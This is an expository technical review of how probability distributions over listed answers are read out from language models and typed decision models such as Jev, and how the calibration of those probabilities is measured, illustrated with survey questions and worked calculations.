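# Eliciting probability distributions from language models by scoring listed answer options, and the calibration of the resulting conditional probabilities

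## Option probabilities, conditional probabilities and calibration

Researchers can obtain a probability distribution from a language model by giving it a question with a fixed list of answers and measuring the probability the model assigns to each one. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software ordinarily uses these probabilities to generate text by picking a token, appending it and repeating, but researchers can compare the listed answers without generating any text. People use the results to estimate how a population would answer a survey, to forecast one person's choice, or to gauge a model's confidence in an exam answer. If the prompt already contains some of a respondent's answers, the results can be treated as estimates of conditional probabilities, which can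 be multiplied in sequence to estimate the probability of a whole combination of answers. These estimates are usually judged by their calibration. Roughly, a forecaster is calibrated if the things it rates at 70% happen 70% of the time.

### Reading one survey question

In September 2019 the Pew Research Center asked members of its American Trends Panel, a standing group of US survey respondents, whether they had an IRA, a 401K or a similar retirement account. To put this to a language model, a researcher writes out the question, lists "A: Yes" and "B: No", and ends the prompt with the word "Answer:". The model then spreads its probability over its entire vocabulary, which according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, typically holds 50 to 200 thousand tokens. Suppose 0.42 lands on A, 0.18 on B and the remaining 0.40 on everything else. Dropping everything else and rescaling gives

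$$r = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)} = \frac{0.42}{0.42+0.18} = 0.70$$

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) apply this formula in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. They also swap the order of the answers and average the results, because models tend to favour particular positions in a list. The pair 0.70 and 0.30 is an option distribution, a set of probabilities that sum to one and that the researcher interprets as the model's probabilities for the listed answers. The procedure that produces it is called a readout, and a readout that uses the labels A and B in this way is called label scoring. Other readouts score the full text of each answer or have the model write a number, and they can give different results for the same model.

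Typed decision models, which first appeared in September 2026, return probabilities over options supplied by the caller and write no text. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, is the first that researchers have studied widely. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data (*Typed Decision Models*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell how Jev computes its probabilities. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) observes only that they resemble token probabilities.

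The probabilities obtained from an ordinary language model depend heavily on its stage of training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Further training on instructions and preferred responses produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes pretraining as consisting entirely of estimating a well-calibrated distribution over the next token. Instruction tuning has other aims and can make the distribution much narrower. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports experiments in which models chose one of thirty integers. One base model gave its most probable choice, 17, a probability of 0.178, while its instruction-tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993.

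### What the number is about

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, asked Jev the retirement question, and it assigned "yes" a probability of 69.7%. Of the panel members they analysed, 56.4% answered "yes". Whether 69.7% is a poor result depends on what the probability is supposed to measure, and the literature contains at least three answers to that.

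A model's probability can describe whether its own answer is correct. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems such as 952 − 55 and had it state its confidence in each answer. If it answers 897 with 61% confidence, the 61% is its stated probability that 897 is correct. Nothing about the subtraction is random, so all the uncertainty lies in the model.

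Another target is a particular person's answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and tested how well a model could reproduce their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire. Always guessing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. A model with the interview and the person's other survey answers in its prompt was right 72.8% of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the participants repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

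Wu and Xiao aim at a third target, the frequency of an answer in a stated population. It matches the individual target in one special case, when all anyone knows about a respondent is that she was drawn at random from the panel. The probability that she said yes then equals the panel's share of yes answers. Once the prompt describes her age, job and savings, a sensible forecast for her moves away from the panel's share of 56.4%, which does not change.

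A model can do passably on one of these targets and badly on another. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave fourteen typed decision models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and asked how each person would answer 68 workplace questions. Averaged over the 100 people, the probabilities came much closer to the survey's answer shares than single rounded answers did. But every model did worse at forecasting each person's own answers than a rule that ignores the person and predicts the answer frequencies of other respondents, mainly because the models' average probabilities still differed from the real shares.

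The population share is also ambiguous. If 60% of respondents say yes, it may be that six people in ten always say yes and the other four always say no, or that everyone says yes on 60% of occasions. Wu and Xiao point out that one recorded answer per person cannot separate these cases, since both produce the same data. Asking each person twice can separate them. If person $i$ says yes with probability $p_i$ each time, independently, then the share who switch answers is the average of $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero when everyone's views are fixed and 48% when everyone says yes with probability 0.6.

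Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, ran this kind of experiment, repeating a two-option question within one survey after a few distracting questions. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents switched answers, compared with the 50% that coin flips would have produced. For a question on which 60% choose one option, 23% would be about halfway between the two extremes, which suggests a mixture of stable differences and wavering.

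How much a forecast for one person can improve depends on whether people differ in stable ways or waver in their own answers. If they differ in stable ways, more facts about a person can move the forecast towards 0 or 1, but if a person has a 0.6 chance of saying yes each time she is asked, no amount of information improves on a forecast of 0.6. A forecast can still be right more often than a person repeats her own earlier answer. Someone who says yes nine times in ten repeats her answer only 82% of the time, but always guessing yes is right 90% of the time.

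### Conditional probability

The probability of B given A is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

or, in words, the fraction of the cases with A that also have B. In the 2019 panel data that Wu and Xiao used, 52.1% of people had credit-card debt, 40.6% had a car loan and 28.0% had both. Among those with card debt, then, 0.280/0.521, or about 54%, had a car loan. The two separate shares (the marginal distributions) could not have revealed this. They are compatible with any overlap from zero to 40.6%, and so with a conditional share anywhere from zero to 78%.

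To get the corresponding conditional probability from a model, a researcher writes the card-debt answer into the prompt and reads off the option distribution for the car loan. The formula $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$ then gives a joint distribution, which is the set of probabilities for all combinations of answers. Each further question adds another conditional probability to the product. The model computes new token probabilities for the longer prompt rather than dividing $P(A \text{ and } B)$ by $P(A)$, so researchers have to test whether these behave as conditional probabilities of a single joint distribution.

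### Calibration and the error measures

Write $Y=1$ if the event happens, for instance if the respondent said yes, and $Y=0$ if not. Let $X$ be the information in the prompt and $f(X)$ the probability the model gives. The model is calibrated if, for every value $r$ that it gives out,

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=r) = r$$

A model is calibrated if, among cases given probability $r$, the event happens in a fraction $r$. This definition depends on the population, and one set of scores cannot in general be calibrated for several populations at once. Cruz and colleagues therefore tell the model in the prompt that the population is US residents surveyed in 2018.

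Conditional calibration asks for the same property separately in each group $g$:

$$P(Y=1 \mid G=g,\; f(X)=r) = r$$

Conditional calibration requires the observed fraction to match the predicted probability within each group, such as women, men, or people who gave a certain earlier answer. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an extension called multicalibration, which requires this match across a collection of groups that may overlap. If the groups are so narrow that everyone in a group has an identical prompt, the model gives them all the same probability, and conditional calibration requires it to be the true conditional probability. Few datasets contain enough identical cases to check this directly.

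In practice most studies report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the $n$ cases into bins by the model's probability $r_i$, often ten bins of equal width, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{r}_m - \bar{y}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin $m$, $\bar{r}_m$ their average probability and $\bar{y}_m$ the average of their outcomes $y_i$, each 1 or 0. ECE is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. For example, if a bin holds 100 cases and the model gives each a 0.7 probability of yes, 70 of the answers should be yes. ECE can miss errors because those in opposite directions cancel within a bin, and in small samples a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a positive ECE by chance. When there are more than two options, researchers usually compute ECE only on the option with the highest probability. Porcedda objects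 in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) that this does not test whether each of the other probabilities is calibrated. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) also lists this restriction among ECE's main drawbacks.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. For questions with several options, another version adds up the squared errors over all of them. It runs from 0 to 2, and with two options it is twice the score defined above. Both versions compare a probability with a single outcome, so neither can average zero when outcomes vary. Under the first version, a forecast of $r$ for an event with true probability $p$ has expected score $(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. When $r = p$, the first term is zero but $p(1-p)$ remains, so a perfectly calibrated model can have a Brier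 score above zero, as Lin and colleagues remark.

Total variation distance compares two whole distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same options:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}|p_k - q_k|$$

Total variation distance is the least probability mass that must be moved to make two distributions equal. For the retirement question, the model's "yes" is 13.3 points too high and its "no" 13.3 points too low, so the distance is 0.133. For another Pew question, on whether men and women are good at similar things in the workplace, Jev gave 61.3% to "similar" against a human share of 63.3%, a distance of about 0.02. Unlike ECE and the Brier score, total variation distance requires an estimate of the true distribution, which in survey work requires many respondents per question.

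### Calibrated overall, wrong in both groups

Suppose 20% of people in one group of 500 have a retirement account, compared with 80% in another group of 500, and a model gives every person a 50% probability of having one. Half of the 1,000 people have an account, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero, even though its probabilities are 30 points too high for the first group and 30 points too low for the second. Any constant forecast equal to the overall rate also has an ECE of zero. If the groups are defined by an earlier answer, such as whether the person has a savings account, the model does not use the information its probabilities were meant to be conditioned on.

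The table sets this forecast beside three others for the same 1,000 people.

| Forecast for the 20% group / the 80% group | ECE | Average gap within groups | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20% / 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 10% / 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0% / 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

ECE is the same for the forecast of 50% for everyone and for the correct forecast. The Brier score is better for the correct one, because it also depends on how well a forecast separates people whose outcomes differ.

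The last column, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well the forecasts rank people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with an account received a higher probability than a randomly chosen person without one, with ties counting half. AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. The forecasts of 10% and 30% put the groups in the right order, so they have the same AUC as the correct probabilities, even though they are so low that their Brier score is worse than that of the constant 50% forecast.

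Something similar happens with real models. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that on Jev's yes/no question type, cases where the right answer was yes often received probabilities below 0.5 despite a high AUC, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed many of them. A model with this fault is easier to correct than one that gives everybody 50%, because a researcher with enough observed outcomes can replace "10%" with 20% and "30%" with 80%. Replacing a constant 50% with another number would still give both groups the same probability.

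### Questions with one correct answer

Much of what researchers know about calibration comes from exam-style benchmarks, where each question has an answer key. For example, *JEV versus LLMs* cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 on a subset of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU before post-training and 0.074 after it. These figures compare the model's confidence with how often its answers are correct. Cruz and colleagues argue that such tests cannot show whether a model represents real variation in outcomes, because the questions contain none. The ideal forecast for every item puts probability 1 on the right answer, so a model that answers accurately must be confident to be calibrated, and any uncertainty reflects only gaps in its knowledge.

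A model that always puts 0.99 on the option it rates more likely is calibrated on an exam where it picks the right option 99% of the time. On the retirement question, the same model would give "yes" a probability of 0.99, although the share is 56.4%. Its exam results would not reveal this error.

When people disagree about a question, treating one answer as correct can make accurate probabilities look miscalibrated. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, used a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences relates, choosing among three labels. They built an artificial forecaster that reproduces the human shares exactly, and scored it with the majority label as the correct one, as is customary. Its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was only about 75%, matching the average share of people who chose the majority label,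 so its ECE was 0.25. This was worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. A standard adjustment lowered the classifier's ECE to 0.03, but its probabilities were still an average total variation distance of 0.22 from the human shares.

A fair test of outcome uncertainty needs questions whose answers vary even when the prompt is the same. Cruz and colleagues use census records, in which ten facts about a person don't determine whether she earns more than 50,000 dollars. Because each record gives only one outcome and not its underlying probability, this kind of study can check a model's probabilities on average over groups of people, but not for a single person. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by using a simulated world. They specify every factor that decides, for example, whether a company defaults on its debt, and then show the model a memo that mentions only some of them.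 The probability of default given the memo, 0.123 in one of their cases, can then be calculated exactly.

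## Ways to get a distribution over listed options

Researchers can score the options directly if they have access to the model's token probabilities. Otherwise, they must work from the text the model writes or use a typed decision model, which returns a distribution over the options.

### Scoring the full text of each option

String scoring needs no labels. The researcher appends each option to the question in turn and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an option $o$ with tokens $o_1,\dots,o_n$,

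$$P(o \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(o_t \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

Dividing each product by the sum over all the options gives the option distribution.

Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so long options tend to score lower than short ones. A common remedy averages the log probability over the tokens before renormalizing. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, write this as

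$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\log P(o_i \mid x), \qquad r_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in option $i$. Another remedy allows for the fact that some phrases are common whatever the question. It divides $P(o \mid x)$ by the option's prior probability, meaning the probability the model gives the same words without the question. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, estimate this prior by deleting the question and its context from the prompt.

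These choices can matter a lot. Suppose a survey question offers "Often" and "Hardly ever". Given the question, the model assigns a probability of 0.04 to "Often", 0.03 to "Hardly", and 0.9 to "ever" after "Hardly". Without the question, it assigns 0.010 to "Often" and 0.003 to "Hardly ever".

| Scoring rule | Score of "Often" | Score of "Hardly ever" | Resulting probability of "Often" |
|---|---|---|---|
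| Plain product | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.60 |
| Averaged over tokens | 0.040 | 0.164 | 0.20 |
| Divided by prior | 4 | 9 | 0.31 |

Averaging over tokens overcorrects here because "ever" follows "Hardly" almost automatically, so it raises the average but adds little information about the respondent. Dividing by the prior has a different weakness. By Bayes' rule, it ranks the options by how probable the question would be given each answer, so an answer that suits many questions gets an artificially low score, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. The ratios can also exceed one, so they are not probabilities until rescaled. If the model favours "Often" partly because people often give that answer, the correction also removes information that a survey researcher wants.

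None of these rules accounts for synonyms. In an example from Wiegreffe and colleagues, someone wants to submerge themselves in water, and the options are "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put much of its probability on correct but unlisted answers such as "bath" or "bathtub", and "puddle" can then win. Researchers rarely know every synonym, so they usually can't add all the missing probability back. But synonyms cannot change the winner when the total probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if "whirlpool bath" gets 0.55 and "puddle" gets 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other strings. Even if every one of those strings meant "puddle", its total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win.

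That guarantee covers the ranking but not the probabilities. Renormalizing gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55/0.90, or 0.61, but its share could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65 depending on what the other strings mean. This difference matters for measuring calibration even when it doesn't matter for measuring accuracy.

Moving more probability onto the listed options reduces the uncertainty. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this by printing the options in the prompt and adding solved examples, and tested six models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. With two examples, synonyms could have changed at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' predictions on any benchmark. But putting more probability on the options did not always raise accuracy, which fell substantially for two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie. Printing the options can make a model more likely to produce one of them without making it better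 at choosing the right one. The prior correction improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options, but generally reduced it for models that benefited from having them in the prompt.

### Scoring labels

Label scoring prints the options in the prompt and compares one token per option, so the calculation no longer depends on the options' lengths, but it does depend on their labels and order. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to label A, which stands for option X, and 0.10 to label B, which stands for option Y. Renormalizing gives X 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If the researcher swaps the labels and the model then gives each label 0.20, X gets 0.50. Averaging over the two orders gives X 0.625.

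Averaging is only one convention, and others give different answers. If being labelled A always multiplies an option's odds by the same factor, the right correction is the geometric mean of the odds. X has odds of 3 to 1 in one order and 1 to 1 in the other, so the geometric mean is $\sqrt{3}$ to 1, or a probability of 0.634. This is close to the average of 0.625, but the two methods differ more when a model is very confident in one order. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50 average to 0.745, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.91.

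Five options can appear in 120 orders, so researchers often use only the five rotations of the list, which put every option in every position once. Another correction takes less computation. It involves measuring how much probability each label receives when the prompt has no real content, then dividing that preference out. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open system that turns existing language models into typed decision models, uses a related correction and also measures the extra computation needed to average over layouts.

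Label scoring also discards probability on unlisted tokens. In the retirement example, renormalizing to 0.70 assumes that the 0.40 on other tokens would split between "yes" and "no" in the same proportion as the other 0.60. The probability of "yes" would be 0.82 if all of that 0.40 belonged to other ways of saying yes, and 0.42 if it all belonged to ways of saying no. It therefore helps to report the total probability on the labels alongside the renormalized result.

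Sometimes the first token of a reply isn't an answer. A chatbot may open with a sentence instead, so the probability of "A" also includes replies that begin with the article. *Typed Decision Models* cites earlier work in which the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models disagreed with the answers the models then wrote. *JEV versus LLMs* reports a test in which an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, had to label the sentiment of 945 tweets about Supreme Court decisions. Without examples in the prompt, it replied in prose to 941 of them. Scores computed from the first token correlated at 0.668 with expert ratings, compared with 0.841 when the prompt included six labelled examples. The lower correlation largely reflects how Qwen begins a prose reply, though the examples may also have helped in other ways.

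The two readouts can also agree perfectly. *Typed Decision Models* reviews a study by Zhou and colleagues on image questions in which, whenever the model wrote a valid option, it was the one with the highest label probability. A researcher can check for this agreement with little compute by letting the model answer a sample of the questions in full.

Many commercial interfaces do not return all the token probabilities that label scoring requires. In autumn 2026, according to *JEV versus LLMs*, OpenAI returned at most the five most probable tokens at each position for GPT-6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, and none if the model reasoned before answering. Anthropic returned no token probabilities. Companies that host open models often limit how many they return too, although anyone who runs the weights can compute all of them. On a nine-point scale, a limit of five leaves at least four points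 without a probability. Each missing point could have any probability from zero up to that of the fifth token. If the fifth token has a probability of 0.02, four missing points could have a total probability of up to 0.08.

### Asking about each option separately

A researcher can instead ask one yes/no question per option, such as "Did she answer 'Often'?", and rescale the results. If $q_k$ is the probability of "yes" for option $k$, then

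$$r_k = \frac{q_k}{\sum_j q_j}$$

One method is to ask the model a separate yes-or-no question about each option, then divide each probability of "yes" by their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 add up to 1.2 and become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The options never appear together in a list, so their order can't affect the answers. However, this takes one question per option, and the model judges each option without considering the alternatives. It may also say "yes" too readily to all of them. Rescaling hides this problem, so the unscaled sum is worth reporting.

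*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) compares listing all the options in one question with asking about each option separately, using three typed decision models: Jev, Liquid AI's d1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. One question asked which tennis player is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin, and offered ten passages as possible evidence. Answering it takes two passages, one with each player's date of birth. When the passages were listed together, Jev gave the Rubin passage 0.93 and the Sharapova passage 0.07, a ratio of about thirteen to one. When it was asked about each passage separately, it gave them 0.31 and 0.14, a ratio of about two to one.

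Probabilities over a list must sum to one, which makes sense if exactly one option can be true, as in a survey item that permits a single answer but not one that says "select all that apply." When the options are exclusive, a single question listing them all can work better than a separate question for each. *JEV versus LLMs* had Jev assign 37,709 terrorist incidents to nine attack types, using both a nine-way question and nine separate questions. The nine-way question alone was right for 3,534 incidents, and the separate questions alone were right for 728. However, this comparison only considers which option ranked highest. In one simulation of population experiments that *Typed Decision Models* reviews, separate questions followed by rescaling gave better calibrated probabilities.

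### Repeated sampling and written reasoning

One way to estimate the distribution is to ask the model the same question $N$ times and count the answers, which requires access only to its text output. If $n_k$ replies match option $k$, the estimated probability of that option is $n_k/N$. Counting works with replies in any wording, as long as each can be matched to an option.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this approach in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*. They draw ten answers from the model and count how many match the answer it gives when it always picks the most probable token. They prefer this count to multiplying token probabilities because many strings can express one answer, and because software usually alters the probabilities before it draws a token.

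The temperature setting $T$ raises each token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so only $T=1$ leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Cole and colleagues used $T=0.5$, which turns a 70/30 split into 84/16 for a one-token answer. This does little harm if answers are only being ranked by confidence, but someone estimating survey shares would be sampling from the wrong distribution.

Small samples are also noisy. The standard error of the estimated share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For $p=0.7$, this is 14 percentage points with ten replies and 5 with a hundred. An option with a true probability of 5% is absent from a sample of ten replies about 60% of the time.

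Sampling becomes more important when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Let $c$ stand for one possible line of reasoning. The probability that the model eventually gives answer $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Reading the label probabilities after the reasoning gives only $P(y \mid x, c)$ for the one line of reasoning $c$ that was sampled. Suppose 70% of the possible lines conclude "yes" and give it a probability of 0.99, while the rest conclude "no" and give "yes" a probability of 0.01. Across all the lines, the probability of "yes" is $0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.70$, but a single run gives 0.99 or 0.01 because the final token mostly copies the conclusion already reached in the text. To estimate the 0.70, a researcher has to sample many lines of reasoning and average their label probabilities.

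In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a model so that its first-token distribution over the option labels matches the distribution it would reach after reasoning. The aim is to get the benefit of reasoning without writing it out each time. They have released models trained this way as SII-Decision.

### Stated probabilities and rankings

A model can also write out the distribution, for example "Yes 70%, No 30%". This works through any text interface, and *Typed Decision Models* notes that TypeSafe's own software for comparing Jev with language models uses this method. These verbalized probabilities are a different quantity from token probabilities, and the two may disagree. The probability of the token "A" is how likely the model is to answer A, while "70%" is text the model generates, and it might write "60%" on another attempt. The written numbers also may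 not add up to 100%.

Rankings provide even less. If a model puts X above Y and Y above Z, the order fits probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 about as well as 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. To get numbers, a researcher has to assume a model of how the rankings come about. The Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce, gives each option a positive weight $w$ and fills the ranking from the top. At each step the chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the options still left:

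$$P(o_1 \succ o_2 \succ \dots \succ o_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} w_j}$$

If options X, Y and Z have weights of 5, 3 and 2, X comes first with probability 0.5. Y then comes second with probability 3/5, so the ranking X, Y, Z has probability 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.30.

The weights come from fitting this formula to many rankings, which have to vary. If the only ranking is X, then Y, then Z, the best fit makes X's weight enormously larger than Y's, and Y's enormously larger than Z's, because that makes the observed order almost certain. With two options at a time, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, in which X beats Y with probability $w_X/(w_X+w_Y)$. *JEV versus LLMs* uses the Bradley-Terry model to place European parties on a left-right scale from many judgments of which of two parties is further right. It reports that pairwise scaling takes about 20 times as many calls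 as rating each text once. Even a good fit gives only the chance that an option wins a comparison. To get the probability that a respondent picks the option, a researcher also has to fit the scale to real answers.

### A comparison of the methods

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same questions, which test whether a reader understands irony, metaphor, indirect requests and other non-literal language. Each question has two, four or five options. They tested four models from OpenAI, Meta and Google using five methods: free text, string scoring, label scoring, a rating of each option on a five-point scale, and the similarity between the model's internal representations of the question and of each option.

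Label scoring gave the best results for three of the four models. For the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free text did slightly better than label scoring, and even string scoring beat it. Ratings and similarity scores generally did worse. For one of the GPT models, the best method depended on the kind of question. The choice of method mattered most for the weaker models.

This gives some reason to start with label scoring, though the evidence is narrow. The study used models from 2023 or earlier and measured how often each method picked the intended reading and how well that rate fit the human rate. The researchers left the full distribution over options to future work, and a method can pick the best option but still assign the wrong probability to every option.

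### What a typed decision model returns

Typed decision models extract the distribution themselves. A request contains a state (the text to judge) and one or more questions. Duan and colleagues write each decision as a state, an instruction and criteria that define the permitted answers. For the retirement question, the state could describe the respondent, the instruction would be the survey question, and the criteria would list "yes" and "no".

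Jev has three main question types:

- Choice returns a probability for each of up to 255 named options, which can carry written definitions.
- Score takes two to ten levels described in words, such as "never" to "always", and returns a probability for each level along with their weighted average.
- Noul returns the probability that a statement is true.

Version 1.14 added a type called Box, which locates an object in an image, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026).

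Jev also returns a "confidence" for each Choice, which is easy to misread as a probability. The confidence equals $(p-1/n)/(1-1/n)$, where $n$ is the number of options and $p$ is the top probability, so a two-option answer with a top probability of 0.75 has a confidence of 0.50.

According to TypeSafe's documentation, Jev reads the state once and evaluates all the questions in parallel, each independently of the others. *JEV versus LLMs* tested this by asking the same questions together and one at a time, and the probabilities differed no more than they do between identical requests. Sending ten survey questions in one request therefore yields ten marginal distributions. To make one answer depend on another, a researcher has to write that other answer into the state.

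Jev can take a binary question as a Noul, a two-option Choice or a Score, and the type sometimes affects the results. On questions with known odds, *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* found that Choice tended to give very high probabilities to events that were at least 50% likely, while Noul and Score behaved similarly to each other. But *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models decide to act, got the same results whether models judged a statement or chose between "use" and "avoid". So it is worth trying more than one type on a new task.

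OpenAI made its version, the Decisions API, generally available on October 22, 2026. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as built with GPT-6 Luna for questions with bounded answers. Willison (2026), in *Release*, found it very similar to Jev, with the same three question types. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放*, reports that OpenAI changed how the existing model runs and did not train a separate one from scratch. An ordinary language model can evidently support this kind of interface. Unlike Jev and d1 in Munot's tests, OpenAI's model can refuse a question and return no probabilities, which would leave gaps in survey data.

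### How the open versions compute their probabilities

Several open models accept requests like Jev's. Some put a marker token beside each option and compute a number $z_i$ at each marker. They then convert these numbers into probabilities, in the notation of Azizi and colleagues, by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is a temperature that developers set to improve calibration. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers a two-option probability of 0.90 to 0.75.

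Others, including the SII-Decision models, use the ordinary next-token scores of the option labels and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. With $\tau = 1$ this is the same as label scoring, because a language model divides each token's $e^{z}$ by the same total over the whole vocabulary, and that total cancels when the researcher renormalizes over the options. A third design averages the model's internal representation over an option's name and definition before scoring it. *AnyJev Technical Report* also describes versions that score each candidate separately. Some developers train their models for the task, often with a loss that includes the Brier score, while SemIf-4B scores option letters with an unmodified Qwen model.

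Typed decision models share the distortions of label scoring. Munot tested for position effects by sending lists of five identical copies of a correct option, so each copy should have received a probability of 0.20. The highest probability exceeded the lowest by an average of 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, depending on the dataset, and by 37 to 79 points for the other two models. Those two chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers. Jev usually chose the first copy on one dataset, but it chose the last copy 56% of the time on another dataset about violations of human rights law.

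Identical copies are an extreme case, because almost nothing but position distinguishes them. When a list had one correct option, moving it from first to tenth place changed the accuracy of Jev and d1 by at most four points. Position may matter most when the options are nearly tied, which would be a problem for survey research, where the interesting questions often divide people.

A model can also rely more on the names of the options than on their definitions. Azizi and colleagues studied three versions of an open model called LAYA, and one scored about 85% on ordinary classification tasks with or without the definitions. They then wrote customer-support questions in which only the definition contained the rule, such as sending a refund request from a customer on a certain plan to a senior colleague. On these questions, calling the options A and B instead of "escalate" and "hold" raised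 accuracy by 15 points.

Another open model, VON, gave the same probabilities whatever the options were called. The difference came from one line of code, which writes an option's name and definition into LAYA's input but only the definition into VON's. When the researchers removed the names from LAYA's input, the effect of names disappeared. When they added names to VON's, its accuracy fell from 85% to 23% in cases where a name contradicted its definition. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that renaming options changed Jev's answers, and attributed this to the component that produces the probabilities. The LAYA and VON experiments count against that explanation for open models, and an ordinary language model scoring the same names showed the effect at least as strongly. Nobody outside TypeSafe can repeat the experiment on Jev's code, but anyone can ask Jev the same question twice with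 different option names and compare the results.

### Rounding and repeated calls

Jev and GPT-6 Luna Decisions return probabilities with two decimals, while d1 returns them at full precision. *JEV versus LLMs* found that 14.8% of the Choice and Score probabilities in about 496,000 Jev responses were exactly zero, presumably because the underlying values were below 0.005. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which used Jev to extract facts from police reports of car crashes, describes 0.01 as the smallest probability Jev can return. According to *Typed Decision Models*, there were no zeros in 2.4 million answers from that study. Different question types might explain the difference, since the zeros were in Choice and Score answers.

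Both kinds of rounding distort the probabilities of rare events. If an event occurs in one report in a thousand and the model never gives a probability below 0.01, the average probability it gives that event will be at least ten times too high. Rounding to zero is worse when a researcher multiplies several conditional probabilities, because a single zero gives the whole combination of answers a probability of zero. Rounding errors in nonzero values also compound when the values are multiplied. A reported 0.02, for example, can stand for anything from 0.015 to 0.025, an error of up to a quarter of the reported value.

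Jev's answers also vary between identical calls. When *JEV versus LLMs* repeated 1,000 paired comparisons, Jev made the same choice 98.0% of the time but gave exactly the same probabilities only 40.7% of the time. The probabilities changed by 0.012 on average. These results contradict *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, which calls Jev's responses deterministic. The variation is small enough to ignore for most single questions. When small differences matter, researchers can average over repeated calls, as *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* did with ten calls per question.

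### Matched comparisons with label scoring

If typed decision models compute something so close to label scoring, they need to be compared with it to show what the new design adds. *Typed Decision Models* audits 28 papers that appeared between September 19 and 24, 2026, within nine days of Jev's release. Of the 27 that evaluate a model, 21 have no comparison with label probabilities from an ordinary language model, so they can't show what the design adds. When these 21 compare Jev with language models at all, they have the language models write their answers, so a difference could come from the model, the training or the readout.

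Five papers examine label probabilities. In the closest match, Yu and Yao trained a specialized output component and an ordinary label readout on the same model, with the same data and training budget. Both averaged 76.1% accuracy. A version of the specialized component trained with at most four options performed much worse when given eight.

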